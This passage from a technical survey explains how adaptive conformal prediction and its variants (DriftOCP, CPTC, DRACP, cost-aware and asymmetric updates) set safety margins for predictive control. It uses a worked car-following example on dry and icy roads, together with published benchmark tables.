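Suppose the car keeps a large, fixed set of dry-road scores. The correct half-width on ice, 0.66 m, is their 99.9% quantile, so the working level has to fall from 0.1 to 0.001. By the sum above, this takes

0.099/γ

misses beyond the permitted one in ten. That is about ten excess misses at γ = 0.01 and two at γ = 0.05. Gibbs and Candès derive the same total for a simplified version without random variation, and they conclude that no general proof could promise much better behaviour just after the start.

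Larger steps reduce the excess misses but make coverage less stable. The table shows the effects for the car's Gaussian errors, with times calculated without random variation.

| γ | Excess misses | Seconds on ice until coverage reaches 80% | Standard deviation of coverage on a steady dry road | Infinite intervals after a long time on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 86 | 1.5 points | 29% |
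| 0.01 | 10 | 43 | 2.1 points | 38% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 9 | 4.7 points | 56% |

The last column shows a problem that persists after the car has adapted. At γ = 0.01, one miss lowers the working level from its correct value of 0.001 to −0.008, and the next nine intervals are infinite. Over a long icy drive, 38% of the intervals are infinite, and the finite ones cover only 84% of outcomes. Average coverage is exactly 90%, but the car alternates between intervals that are too narrow for ice and infinite ones that its planner cannot use.

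Refreshing the stored scores helps because errors from the icy road gradually replace those from the dry road, so the working level can return towards 0.1. The same sum then implies that the car has fewer misses than permitted while the level rises. If the road dries before the scores have changed, the level rises on the dry road, and ten extra misses on ice are offset by ten fewer than permitted in dry conditions, where the car least needed the reduction.

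A variant adjusts the half-width q directly:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(miss(t) − α),

where the step size η is now in metres. With η = 3 cm, a miss widens the interval by 2.7 cm on each side and a covered outcome narrows it by 0.3 cm. Moving from 0.33 m to 0.66 m takes 11 excess misses, about as many as before. But the half-width then stays near 0.66 m, and coverage on ice varies with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, without infinite intervals. If no score can exceed a limit B, the number of misses never differs from the permitted number by more than (B + η)/η. Both versions treat a 1 cm miss like a 1 m miss, which severity-weighted updates avoid.

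### Correct averages from useless intervals

With a very large step, adaptive conformal inference satisfies its guarantee almost perfectly, but its intervals give the driver almost no information. With γ = 10 and a starting level of 0.1, every block of ten steps contains exactly one miss. Eight or nine of the ten intervals are infinite, and in many blocks the miss comes from an empty interval.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses a stricter measure than average coverage. At each step, it takes the probability that the interval covers the next outcome, given everything observed so far, and adds that probability's distance from 90% to the regret. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, long-run average coverage is correct, but a method can have correct average coverage and still have high regret. For example, an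 infinite interval adds 0.1 and an empty one adds 0.9, so a method that repeats nine infinite intervals and one empty one averages 90% coverage while adding 1.8 to its regret every ten steps.

### Choosing the step automatically

Gibbs and Candès prove an upper bound on the coverage error that is lowest when γ is proportional to the square root of the distance the ideal working level moves per step. Engineers seldom know that distance in advance.

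If the data distribution never changes, the step can shrink over time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies half-width updates with steps c/t^(1 − β), where β lies between 0 and 1. It cites a 2024 result by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates that the half-width converges to the correct value for independent data from a fixed distribution if β is below 1/2. The average miss rate also approaches α for any scores bounded by B, and after T steps it differs from α by at most ((B + c)/c)T^(−β).

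Small steps slow recalibration when the road changes late in a drive. If c is 1 m and β is 0.4, the step shrinks to 0.7 cm after an hour. Reaching the correct half-width on ice then takes about 45 excess misses, compared with 11 for a constant step of 3 cm.

Other methods run several step sizes side by side. *Fully adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès developed in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), averages the working levels of several copies, giving more weight to those that have recently estimated the quantile well. *Strongly adaptive* online conformal prediction also combines copies, but starts them at different times and gives them different lifetimes, so that some rely only on recent data. *Conformal PID control*, based on the standard industrial controller, adjusts the half-width in response to the latest miss, the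 accumulated excess of misses and the change since the previous step.

Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, points out that the summing proof covers a single step size and does not carry over directly to an average with changing weights. The standard theory instead bounds how much worse the average can do than the best single step size, which may itself be poor.

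### Tight long-run coverage against steady coverage

Even with perfect 90% intervals, the number of misses varies by chance. If steps are independent, its standard deviation is 30 after 10,000 steps and 300 after a million. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 always keeps the number of misses within 91 of the target, which is 10% of steps. On a long, steady drive, it can stay within that bound only by repeatedly moving the interval away from its correct width.

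In November 2026 Gui and colleagues proved how much such a promise must cost. They consider every method that satisfies

|number of misses − αT| ≤ κT^(1 − β)

for all T and any sequence of data, where κ is a constant and a larger β means a tighter limit. They then suppose that the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution, and count the steps at which the outcome lies in only one of two sets: the method's own and that of an ideal method with exact coverage. For the best possible method, the worst-case expected count grows in proportion to

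T^max(1/2, β).

Learning an unknown distribution leads to a count of order √T, even with split conformal prediction. Limits with β up to 1/2 therefore add nothing to the count, apart from constants. Above 1/2, the limit is tighter than the natural variation in misses, and the method has to override good intervals more and more often. At β = 1, which corresponds to a constant step size, the count grows in proportion to T, so coverage never settles however long the road stays the same.

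A simple method achieves the best rate. It uses ordinary split conformal intervals and keeps a running count of misses. It returns an infinite interval if another miss would break the upper limit, and an empty one if another covered outcome would break the lower limit. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps does worse, with a count of order T^((1 + β)/2). At β = 1/2, this is T^0.75, compared with T^0.5 for the simple method. Simulations of 250,000 steps agreed with both rates.

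A car cannot use a deliberately empty interval. Gui and colleagues also consider separate limits on too many and too few misses, in which case the looser limit determines the rate. An engineer can therefore limit excess misses tightly and leave over-coverage almost unrestricted without worsening the rate.

The theorem measures performance in steady conditions, and the method that attains the best rate adapts poorly to change. Suppose the car has driven for an hour on a dry road with β = 1/2 and κ = 1/2, and its misses so far match the permitted number. The limit then allows 30 excess misses, so the car can spend more than a minute and a half on ice at about 59% coverage before the method intervenes by issuing infinite intervals. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep intervals informative under drift while enforcing such a limit.

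### Restarting after a change

Liang and colleagues propose to discard old errors once the record of misses shows that the distribution has changed. Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on. Within a round the half-width stays fixed at a quantile of the errors from the previous round. After every outcome, the method examines each stretch of the current round that ends at the present step and calculates

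|number covered − 0.9 × length| / √length.

If any of these values exceeds a threshold, the method declares a change and starts again with a round of three steps. Checking every starting point matters when coverage is too high for a while and then too low, because the two errors would cancel in a single running total.

A restart discards the dry-road errors but leaves few others to calibrate on. The car keeps its old half-width for the first three steps. If it then sets the half-width to the largest of the three icy-road errors, coverage averages 75% over the next nine steps. Using the nine errors from those steps gives average coverage between 80% and 90% over the following 27 steps.

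Apart from logarithmic factors, Liang and colleagues prove that regret over T steps with N abrupt changes is at most of order

√((N + 1)T).

For gradual drift, the total coverage error over T steps is of order √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K adds up, over all steps, the largest change in the share of scores below any fixed value. These rates are proven to be the best possible in the worst case for any method that sets its threshold from past scores. With a fixed number of changes, the average coverage error shrinks as the drive gets longer. If the surface changes every 100 seconds, the number of changes N grows with T and the error stays of order 0.1 per step, because the method never collects enough errors from one surface.

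These rates require independent data and a prediction model trained on separate data. A second version retrains the model during operation and has similar rates if replacing one of the m training cases changes a prediction by at most a constant divided by m.

The threshold in the proof is 74 after about an hour, which is far too high for a car. The alarm statistic grows as about 0.31 times the square root of the number of seconds on ice, so it would take 16 hours to reach 74. The car would recalibrate sooner, when its current round ended, but that is still 1.7 hours after the ice began. A threshold of 1.2, which is four standard deviations for a single stretch of steady driving, would typically raise the alarm after about 15 seconds on ice, though the proof doesn't cover it. The choice of alarm statistic and threshold therefore matters more to a driver than the optimal rate.

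### Keeping separate errors for each regime

Restarting is wasteful when regimes return. A car that crosses a dozen frozen bridges in one evening would have to learn the width of its icy errors a dozen times. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, instead keep a separate set of scores and a separate working level for each of a fixed number of regimes. A model trained beforehand estimates the probability of each regime at the next step. Their method, CPTC, then proceeds as follows:

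1. Calculate an interval for each regime from its own scores and working level.
2. Take the most probable regimes until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, and return the union of their intervals.
3. After the outcome, draw one regime at random according to the estimated probabilities, add the new score to its set, and update its working level.

Suppose the stored errors give ±0.33 m for the dry road and ±0.66 m for ice. If the probability of ice is 5%, the dry regime alone has a probability above 90%, so the interval is ±0.33 m. At 20%, both regimes are needed to reach 90%, so the interval is ±0.66 m. The car can widen its margin before its first miss on ice if a road thermometer or similar sensor lets the model predict ice. If earlier bridges have already corrected the working level for ice, the expected number of excess misses is zero instead of 0.099/γ.

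Sun and Yu compared CPTC with other methods on six datasets, with a target coverage of 90%. Two datasets simulate a bouncing ball, one with noise in the observations and one with noise in the motion, and a third simulates a system with three modes. The other three contain real data on road traffic, electricity demand and the movements of dancing bees. Among the other methods, SPCI predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors, and HopCPT uses a neural network to find similar past situations. The table gives coverage in per cent, followed by average interval width.

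| Dataset | Adaptive conformal | SPCI | HopCPT | CPTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, noisy observations | 89.8 / 3.85 | 87.1 / 2.82 | 79.5 / 1.98 | 90.2 / 3.71 |
| Ball, noisy motion | 89.4 / 2.27 | 89.2 / 2.26 | 81.1 / 2.95 | 90.5 / 1.76 |
| Three modes | 89.9 / 6.40 | 84.9 / 3.70 | 90.9 / 9.07 | 95.0 / 2.45 |
| Traffic | 90.0 / 27.8 | 84.4 / 5.32 | 88.9 / 7.50 | 92.4 / 7.92 |
| Electricity | 89.8 / 45.7 | 84.1 / 228 | 86.5 / 156 | 91.2 / 140 |
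| Bees | 86.3 / 4.79 | 79.2 / 1.77 | 72.1 / 1.06 | 92.6 / 0.79 |

Sun and Yu count any coverage below 90% as a failure, which exaggerates CPTC's advantage over adaptive conformal inference, since that method came within 0.7 percentage points of the target on five of the six datasets. CPTC showed a clearer advantage in interval width. Its intervals were narrower than those of adaptive conformal inference on five of the six datasets, and only one-sixth as wide on the bee data. On the electricity data they were three times as wide, although widths there varied enormously between series. The test series had only 60 to 300 steps, which left SPCI and HopCPT little data to learn from.

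On series of 4,000 to 10,000 steps, CPTC, HopCPT and SPCI all reached 90% coverage, and CPTC's intervals were wider than the other two methods' intervals in six of seven tests. CPTC took under five minutes to run on the short series, compared with about an hour for HopCPT and eight to ten hours for SPCI.

Wrong regime labels had surprisingly little effect. When Sun and Yu corrupted half of the true labels in the simulated data, average coverage stayed above 90% and the intervals widened by only 4–11%. The online updates compensate for mislabelled errors, at least on average.

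None of these experiments includes a regime absent from the training data, which is a harder case. A model trained only on dry road and ice has to classify gravel as one or the other, so errors on gravel enter the wrong set of scores. If the model alternates between the two labels, each working level receives only some of the updates and adapts more slowly. The proof of long-run coverage also assumes that the share of time in each regime eventually settles. On an unfamiliar surface, CPTC therefore loses its initial advantage and may do worse than a single working level.

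### Economic forecasts through the inflation surge

Oancea compared online methods on 48 economic series: inflation in the euro area and in each of the 27 EU countries, 13 American macroeconomic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. The inflation tests cover 2019 to 2025, which includes the surge of 2021–23. All methods used the same point forecasts, from models trained once and not updated.

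For each past error, Oancea's own method, DRACP, multiplies four weights that reflect how recent the error is, how typical its inputs are of recent data, how close those inputs are to the current ones, and how likely both sets of inputs are to belong to the same regime. It then corrects for the remaining misses with a working level that averages several step sizes. The table gives one-step-ahead results at a 90% target, with the interval score given as an average rank among the seven methods.

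| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest on any series | Series below 85% | Interval-score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACP | 89.0% | 80.7% | 10 | 3.1 |
| Adaptive conformal | 88.4% | 79.5% | 12 | 4.4 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3% | 80.8% | 12 | 2.7 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 20 | 2.2 |
| Rolling window | 84.1% | 65.5% | 24 | 5.5 |
| Conformal PID | 82.5% | 65.5% | 25 | 4.5 |
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 30 | 5.6 |

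The strongly adaptive method had the best interval scores because its intervals were narrower, but its coverage fell below 85% on 20 of the 48 series. That may be acceptable when average performance is the goal, but for a safety limit the worst series matters more, and there DRACP and the fully adaptive method were practically equal.

Oancea reports that DRACP had the highest coverage during the surge and illustrates this with German and Romanian inflation. DRACP's intervals widened as soon as recent data stopped resembling earlier data, whereas the fully adaptive method adjusted only after misses had accumulated and lost coverage in the meantime. Two countries are weak evidence for a general advantage, and the 28 inflation series all went through the same shock, so they are far from 28 independent tests.

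Removing components one at a time also casts doubt on the explanation. Without the online working level, the average distance from 90% coverage rose from 2.6 to 5.1 points. Without the recency weights, it rose to 3.6. Removing the weights for typical inputs or for regimes, which supposedly allow the early reaction, changed it by at most 0.1 points. These weights may still help at the moment of a break, but most of the method's reliability comes from the kind of update that Gibbs and Candès introduced.

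### Late feedback

All these updates depend on whether the last interval missed. A forecast of the gap ten seconds ahead can't be checked until ten seconds later, and on ice about four misses occur on average before the first one affects the working level. At γ = 0.05, processing those ten outcomes takes the level from 0.1 to about −0.055. The late updates thus overshoot, and a run of infinite intervals follows the run of intervals that were too narrow.

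Oancea measured the effect of delayed outcomes by forecasting up to 12 steps ahead and giving the methods each outcome only when a real forecaster would have known it.

| Steps ahead | DRACP | Fully adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 87.3% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| 12 | 84.2% | 82.2% | 78.6% |

The method with the sharpest intervals at one step lost the most coverage. At 12 steps, split conformal prediction and a rolling window, which don't adjust the working level, had the best interval scores. DRACP kept the highest coverage of the three, but on one series up to 17% of its long-range intervals were infinite, and Oancea left those out of the interval scores. An MPC planner has the same delay in observing errors for the later steps of its plan, although its errors for predictions one second ahead still arrive every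 second and can give an earlier sign that the road has changed.

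## Turning uncertainty into a safety margin

The car must keep its gap above 2 metres. With a margin of m metres, the controller accepts only plans whose predicted gap is at least 2 + m. Only overestimates of the gap matter, because a gap larger than predicted does no harm. When the predicted gap is exactly 2 + m, the risk of a violation is the probability that the actual gap falls short of the prediction by more than m. This is the highest risk the controller accepts, since the risk falls as the predicted gap grows.

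### Margins from the four forms of estimate

If the estimate is a distribution, the margin is one of its quantiles. A shortfall of more than 1.645 standard deviations has a probability of 5%, so limiting the risk to 5% on the dry road requires a margin of 0.33 m. On ice, the same margin leaves a 21% risk, and reducing that to 5% would require 0.66 m.

For an ensemble, the engineer sets the margin by multiplying the spread of the members' predictions by a factor learned from past errors. In the braking example, multiplying the total standard deviation of 0.21 m by 1.55 again gives a margin of 0.33 m. The heavy trailer causes a 0.8 m error, but all the members make the same error, so the spread and the margin stay the same. A car that leaves exactly this margin then has a 99% risk of a violation.

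For an uncertainty set E of possible errors, the controller keeps only those states that stay in the permitted set Y whatever the error:

Y ⊖ E = {y : y + e ∈ Y for every e in E}.

Engineers call this the Pontryagin difference. If Y contains every gap above 2 m and E runs from −0.6 to 0.6 m, the difference is every gap above 2.6 m. *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) subtracts a ball of errors whose radius changes from step to step. When the uncertainty is a set of parameter values, the worst value in the set determines the margin. If the car brakes at 6 to 8 metres per second squared and the model assumes 7, the car may travel 0.5 m further than predicted in the first second of braking and 2 m further in the first two.

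For an ambiguity set, the margin must keep the risk acceptable under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all distributions with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest possible risk is

σ²/(σ² + m²).

Setting this bound to 5% with σ = 0.2 m gives a margin of 0.87 m. In the worst-case distribution, the gap is 0.87 m smaller than predicted in 5% of cases and slightly larger than predicted in the rest. On ice, the same margin gives a risk of 1.5% if the errors are Gaussian, but the worst-case bound rises from 5% to 17%.

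With a Wasserstein set, the margin grows steeply with the radius. The worst distribution moves the largest 5% of shortfalls just beyond the margin. Because these shortfalls have only 5% of the probability, they can move by an average of 20 times the radius. A radius of 0.1 m around the dry-road Gaussian therefore requires a margin of 2.41 m, which is more than the limit.

| Estimate | Margin (m) | Risk at the limit, dry | Risk at the limit, ice |
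|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% quantile | 0.33 | 5% | 21% |
| Hard bound of 0.6 m | 0.60 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Wasserstein set, radius 0.01 m | 0.61 | 0.1% | 6% |
| All distributions with σ = 0.2 m | 0.87 | 0.0007% | 1.5% |
| Wasserstein set, radius 0.1 m | 2.41 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

### Planning several steps ahead

A ten-second plan needs a margin for every second. Suppose the errors of successive seconds are independent and add up, so a prediction k seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 0.2√k m. Dividing a 5% risk equally between the ten seconds allows 0.5% for each, which requires a margin of 2.58 standard deviations. This is larger than necessary, since a gap that is too small after eight seconds is probably still too small after nine.

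The alternative is to calibrate the largest shortfall of each recorded drive, with or without first dividing each error by its typical size at that step.

| Method | Margin after 1 s | After 5 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk divided equally | 0.52 m | 1.15 m | 1.63 m |
| Largest scaled error | 0.45 m | 1.02 m | 1.44 m |
| Largest unscaled error | 1.14 m | 1.14 m | 1.14 m |

Scaling the errors and calibrating on the largest one in each path makes the margin 12% smaller at every step. Without scaling, the margin is smaller at the end of the plan but more than twice as large over the next second, when the car needs it least. Calibrating whole paths also takes less data, because a conformal margin needs at least 199 recorded drives for a 0.5% risk but only 19 for a 5% risk.

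Only the first input of each plan reaches the car. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) calibrates a separate margin for each step ahead and points out that the guarantee for the next move therefore depends only on the first. The later margins still matter because they keep the car away from positions where it has no safe next move.

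### Conformal constraint tightening

Natraj and colleagues calibrate the largest error along the path, and their method works with any planner. They draw planning problems at random, find control sequences that reach the goal in the model, and run those sequences on the real system. A problem's score is the largest distance between the real and predicted states at any step of any sequence. The conformal quantile of the scores becomes the margin. The planner then shrinks the free space and the goal region by this margin, and any plan that solves the tightened problem in the model solves the original one on the real system with probability 1 − α. In theory the score covers every control sequence that works in the model, but the simulations tried ten per problem, so the scores may be too low.

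One simulated system was a vehicle that moved 5–20% slower than its model assumed. The other was a quadrotor with random disturbances and a neural network as its model. Each margin came from 100 planning problems. At the 90% level, every quadrotor plan the planner returned reached its goal without a collision. Plans made without a margin succeeded on about 55% of the same problems. Even at a nominal level of 30%, about 80% of the plans made with a margin succeeded.

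The planner found fewer plans as the nominal level or the vehicle's slowdown increased, because both changes shrank the free space and the goal. The 90% guarantee applies across all problems, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If it solved only half of them, every failure could fall in that half, and up to 20% of the plans the robot carries out could fail. In the simulations, the success rate of these plans stayed above the nominal level. But each slowdown had its own calibration data, so the results don't show how a margin calibrated at 5% slowdown would perform at 20%.

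### Conformalised system level synthesis

A single margin for all situations is too wide where the model is accurate and may be too narrow elsewhere. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) let the margin vary. One neural network predicts the system's next state, and a second predicts the size and direction of the first network's error. Weighted conformal prediction then scales the second prediction into an ellipsoid of possible errors, giving more weight to past errors near the planned state and input.

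The controller feeds these ellipsoids into system level synthesis, a method that optimises the planned path together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. Since the feedback shrinks earlier deviations, the margins don't have to allow for errors accumulating uncorrected. The experiments used 15-step plans and allowed each step a risk of 0.1/15, or 0.67%.

These risks add up to 10% for one plan. When the controller replans at every step, the bound is instead the sum of the first-step risks of all the plans. After 150 plans, this sum reaches 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing, even without allowing for a shift in the data.

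In one test, the training data came from two separate strips of ground, and a simulated car had to cross the area between them, where its steering and acceleration behaved differently. In ten runs, a controller without margins failed twice, one with a fixed-size error set failed once, and the full method never failed. The car's smallest distance from the obstacle averaged 1.32 m without margins and 1.46 m with the full method. In another test, a simulated quadcopter had to avoid a sphere surrounded by a thin layer of unfamiliar downward acceleration. With the full method, it succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four without margins, and one of the two failures was a numerical error without a collision. With so few runs, differences of this size could be due to chance. The margins raised the computing time per step from 54 to 130 milliseconds for the car and from 63 to 222 milliseconds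 for the quadcopter.

Another test started the car outside its training data. At first its one-step errors fell outside the ellipsoids, and they came back inside only as the car added new errors to its calibration set. They came back sooner with 2,250 old calibration errors than with 4,250, because new errors made up a larger share of the set. The method is least reliable just after the car enters unfamiliar conditions. The theory also assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually with state and input. Ice breaks this assumption, and dry-road errors recorded at the same gap and speed still receive almost full weight.

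### When no plan satisfies the new margin

Suppose the car reaches the ice 2.4 m behind the car ahead, closing at 0.3 m/s, and can brake there at no more than 1 m/s². If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap one second later can be at most 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.6 m. The dry-road margin requires 2.33 m, but the margin for ice requires 2.66 m, which no plan can reach.

The usual proof that an MPC problem stays solvable takes the previous plan, drops its first step and adds a final step that keeps the system inside a terminal set, a region where a known control law can hold it. This shifted plan is still admissible if the margins have not grown. Vogel and colleagues ensure this by calculating all margins before operation and tying each one to a fixed moment in the run. They also start each new plan from the state the previous plan predicted instead of the measured state, so an unexpected error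 can't make the problem unsolvable. After a regime change, their optimiser would therefore keep finding plans, but with margins that are too small. The proof in *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* lets the margin change during operation, but its terminal set has to hold the system against every disturbance up to a fixed size, and disturbances in the new regime may exceed that size.

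One remedy is a soft constraint, which lets a plan break the tightened limit but adds a penalty for doing so. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds a slack variable for the amount by which a plan falls short, so the problem always has a solution. In the example, the plan falls short by 6 cm, which raises the risk from 5% to 6.7%. A second later, the gap is opening and the car can meet the full margin. Soft constraints suit small shortfalls like this one, because when the shortfall is large, the best available plan may still end in a collision.

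Widening the margin gradually avoids the jump. The same paper's proof that the slack is usually zero relies on this, with a small learning rate. But the car then drives with too small a margin for a while. If the margin grows from 0.33 to 0.66 m in ten equal steps over ten seconds and the car stays at the limit, the expected number of violations in that time is 1.2. It would be 0.5 if the margin jumped immediately and 2 if it didn't change.

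A stored safe plan can handle larger shortfalls, but only if the engineer computed it for the new regime. The previous second's plan assumed dry-road braking. To always have a plan that works on ice, the car must always keep a gap large enough to carry it out, even on dry roads. In the example, this gap is 2.46 m instead of 2.4 m, and at a closing speed of 1 m/s it is 3.16 m. The controller then always has an admissible plan, which Rahaman and colleagues have to assume for their guarantee under shift.

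*Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (Zheng, Huang and Zhu, 2026) combines soft constraints with a Wasserstein ambiguity set. In the first stage, the controller chooses its inputs. In the second, it adds up and penalises the amounts by which the state exceeds its limits. It minimises the total expected cost under the worst distribution in the set. Disturbances can't make the problem unsolvable, because only the inputs and the undisturbed end state have hard limits.

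The penalty replaces a chosen risk level. In a simplified version for the car, without an ambiguity set, suppose each metre of extra gap adds 1 to the objective and each metre of violation adds 20. The margin that minimises the expected total then has a 1/20 risk of violation, which gives 0.33 m on the dry road and 0.66 m once the recorded errors come from ice. Zheng and colleagues measure distance between distributions by their effect on the constraints, so the worst case concentrates on disturbances that push the state towards a limit.

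The simulations used a small linear system, ten disturbance samples and the same settings throughout, with 20 runs for each kind of disturbance. The states stayed well inside their limits when the disturbances were small. Larger random disturbances caused occasional violations, and a higher penalty made these rarer but worsened average performance. The theory bounds the long-run average cost but not the probability of a violation, and it assumes that the ambiguity set always contains the true distribution. An engineer would need a separate bound on violations for a limit that protects people.

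### Why coverage is not safety

Suppose the car drives for 1,000 seconds and is at its limit behind another car for only 50 of them. A 5% rate of misses on the low side would produce about 50 misses. These are harmless if they all occur when the gap is 30 m, but if they all occur during the 50 seconds at the limit, the car breaks its limit every time. Coverage is the same in both cases. The second case is extreme, but it is realistic for misses to cluster when the cars are close, because hard braking by the car ahead both shortens the gap and makes it harder to predict.

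Adaptive conformal inference reacts in the same way to every miss. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the reaction grow with the harm. Their working level moves by

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ[α − miss(t) × (1 + βc(t))],

where c(t) is the cost of a violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the system stays within its limits. The number β sets how much severity counts, and β = 0 gives back the standard update.

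For the car, suppose the cost is the shortfall below 2 m divided by 2 m, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 100. A harmless miss lowers the working level by 0.009, as before, but a miss that leaves the gap 5 cm too small lowers it by 0.034. On ice the level has to fall from 0.1 to 0.001, which takes about ten excess misses with the standard update but only three 5 cm violations with this one.

A severe violation makes the controller overreact. If the gap falls 50 cm short, the level drops from 0.1 to about −0.16 and then rises by only 0.001 per second, so the controller uses its largest margin for more than two and a half minutes. Wu and colleagues assume that some input always satisfies the constraint, and suggest ensuring this with a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering.

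Given this assumption, they prove that violations occur in at most a share α of steps in the long run and that the average cost is at most α/β. The update drives the average of miss × (1 + βc) towards α. Every violation is also a miss, because the controller keeps the predicted value at least one margin inside the limit. The share of violations therefore can't exceed α, and neither can β times the average cost. With the car's numbers, the average shortfall is at most 2 mm. This bound still permits a collision about every 17 minutes, because a collision has a cost of 1.

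The experiments used four simulated systems whose dynamics changed over time, with tasks designed to push each system towards its limits. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. The table gives results for a car on a hilly track. Lower values are better in every column.

| Update and target α | Violations | Average cost (×10⁻⁴) | Task cost (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 50% | 23.4% | 208 | −2.17 |
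| Standard, 10% | 6.0% | 37.6 | −2.06 |
| Standard, 1% | 0.9% | 2.3 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware, 50% | 4.9% | 41 | −2.02 |
| Cost-aware, 10% | 1.5% | 7.9 | −1.91 |
| Cost-aware, 1% | 0.3% | 0.7 | −1.88 |

In the first row, the standard update missed about half of all outcomes, but the car broke its limits in less than a quarter of the steps, which confirms that many misses are harmless.

At the same target, the cost-aware update had far fewer violations and a lower average cost, but did somewhat worse on the task. Wu and colleagues found the same advantage on all four systems and for learning rates from 0.001 to 0.2. But severity weighting also makes the controller more cautious overall, which an engineer can also do with the standard update by lowering α. The standard update with a 1% target did better in all three columns than the cost-aware update with a 10% target, so the table doesn't show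 that severity weighting beats a stricter target.

Better evidence would come from the moments just after a change. Wu and colleagues show one excerpt from such a period, in a simulated oscillator. The cost-aware controller recovered after a single violation, while the standard one had ten in the same period. The update should produce this behaviour, but we can't tell from one selected excerpt how often it does.

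### Asymmetric intervals

Since only shortfalls endanger the car, a symmetric interval may give it a larger margin than it needs. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval with unequal sides. Two models predict a lower and an upper quantile for the current state. An outcome's score is how far it falls outside these quantiles, and is negative if it lies between them. The method then shifts both ends of the interval by a quantile of past scores, while adaptively updating the working level.

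The controller applies the interval to a control barrier function h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller requires h to keep at least a fixed share of its value from one step to the next, even at the lower end of the interval. This share was a tenth in the main simulations.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a mobile robot and a quadrotor passing an obstacle, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise and a target miss rate of 5%. Without any margin, the mobile robot never finished safely, and the quadrotor finished safely in 40–45% of runs. Every run succeeded with either symmetric or asymmetric intervals, but the asymmetric ones let the robots pass closer to the obstacle. The mobile robot's smallest clearance over all runs was 1.3–1.6% of the obstacle's radius with symmetric intervals and 0.3–0.6% with asymmetric ones. The quadrotor's smallest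 value of h fell from 0.09–0.10 to 0.04–0.06.

These results provide little evidence about regime change. The paper's "time-varying" noise switched at random between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution at every step, which amounts to a fixed mixture of the two. A robot that passes closer also has less room left if the noise grows.

Part of the gain may come from moving misses to the dangerous side. The paper's two quantile models, as defined, predict the size of the error without its sign. For the car's symmetric dry-road errors at a 95% level, this gives an interval from 0.33 m below the prediction to 0.78 m above it, compared with ±0.39 m for the symmetric interval. Both intervals cover 95% of outcomes, but nearly all the asymmetric interval's misses are on the low side, so the risk of a violation at the limit doubles from 2.5% to 5%. An engineer who accepts a 5% risk can get the same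 0.33 m margin more simply by calibrating the shortfalls alone.

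## When a new control policy shifts the data

A wider margin changes how the car drives, and other drivers respond. In slow traffic, for example, a larger gap tempts drivers in the next lane to squeeze in, which the gap predictor doesn't predict. Suppose an engineer calibrates on drives without a margin and gets the usual 0.33 m. If every 10 cm of margin raises the 90% quantile of the errors by 2.5 cm, that quantile rises to 0.41 m when the car uses the 0.33 m margin. Coverage drops to about 81%, although the road, the weather and the tyres are the same as before.

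The engineer can recalibrate on the new drives, but the new margin changes the traffic again. The table shows the margin after each recalibration, for this weak interaction and for a strong one in which every 10 cm of margin adds 12 cm to the errors.

| Interaction | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.33 m | 0.41 m | 0.43 m | 0.44 m | 0.44 m |
| Strong | 0.33 m | 0.73 m | 1.20 m | 1.77 m | 2.46 m |

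When the interaction is weak, the margin settles at 0.44 m, where the margin in use equals the margin needed. There is no such value when the interaction is strong, and the margin grows without limit.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call the shift caused by a new control policy an endogenous distribution shift, and they recalibrate the safety margin repeatedly until it settles. They prove that the margin will settle if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how far the distribution of trajectories moves, in Wasserstein distance, per metre of margin, and the second is how far the error quantile moves per metre of that distance. Their safety guarantee applies only to the final margin, so earlier margins may be too small. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

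They argue that the second sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This seems optimistic, because a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 m allows the largest tenth of the errors to grow by 1 m, which could move the 90% quantile by almost 1 m.

### Allowing for the next policy in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every policy to be safe, including those used before the margin settles. Their method for a car and a pedestrian works in episodes:

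1. Choose a radius r₀ large enough to be safe, and compute a driving policy that respects it.
2. Drive n times with the current policy. Score each drive by the largest distance between the pedestrian's real and predicted positions.
3. Take a high quantile q of these scores.
4. Calculate how far the next policy could shift the pedestrian's path, and add that distance to q to get the next radius.
5. Compute the next policy and return to step 2.

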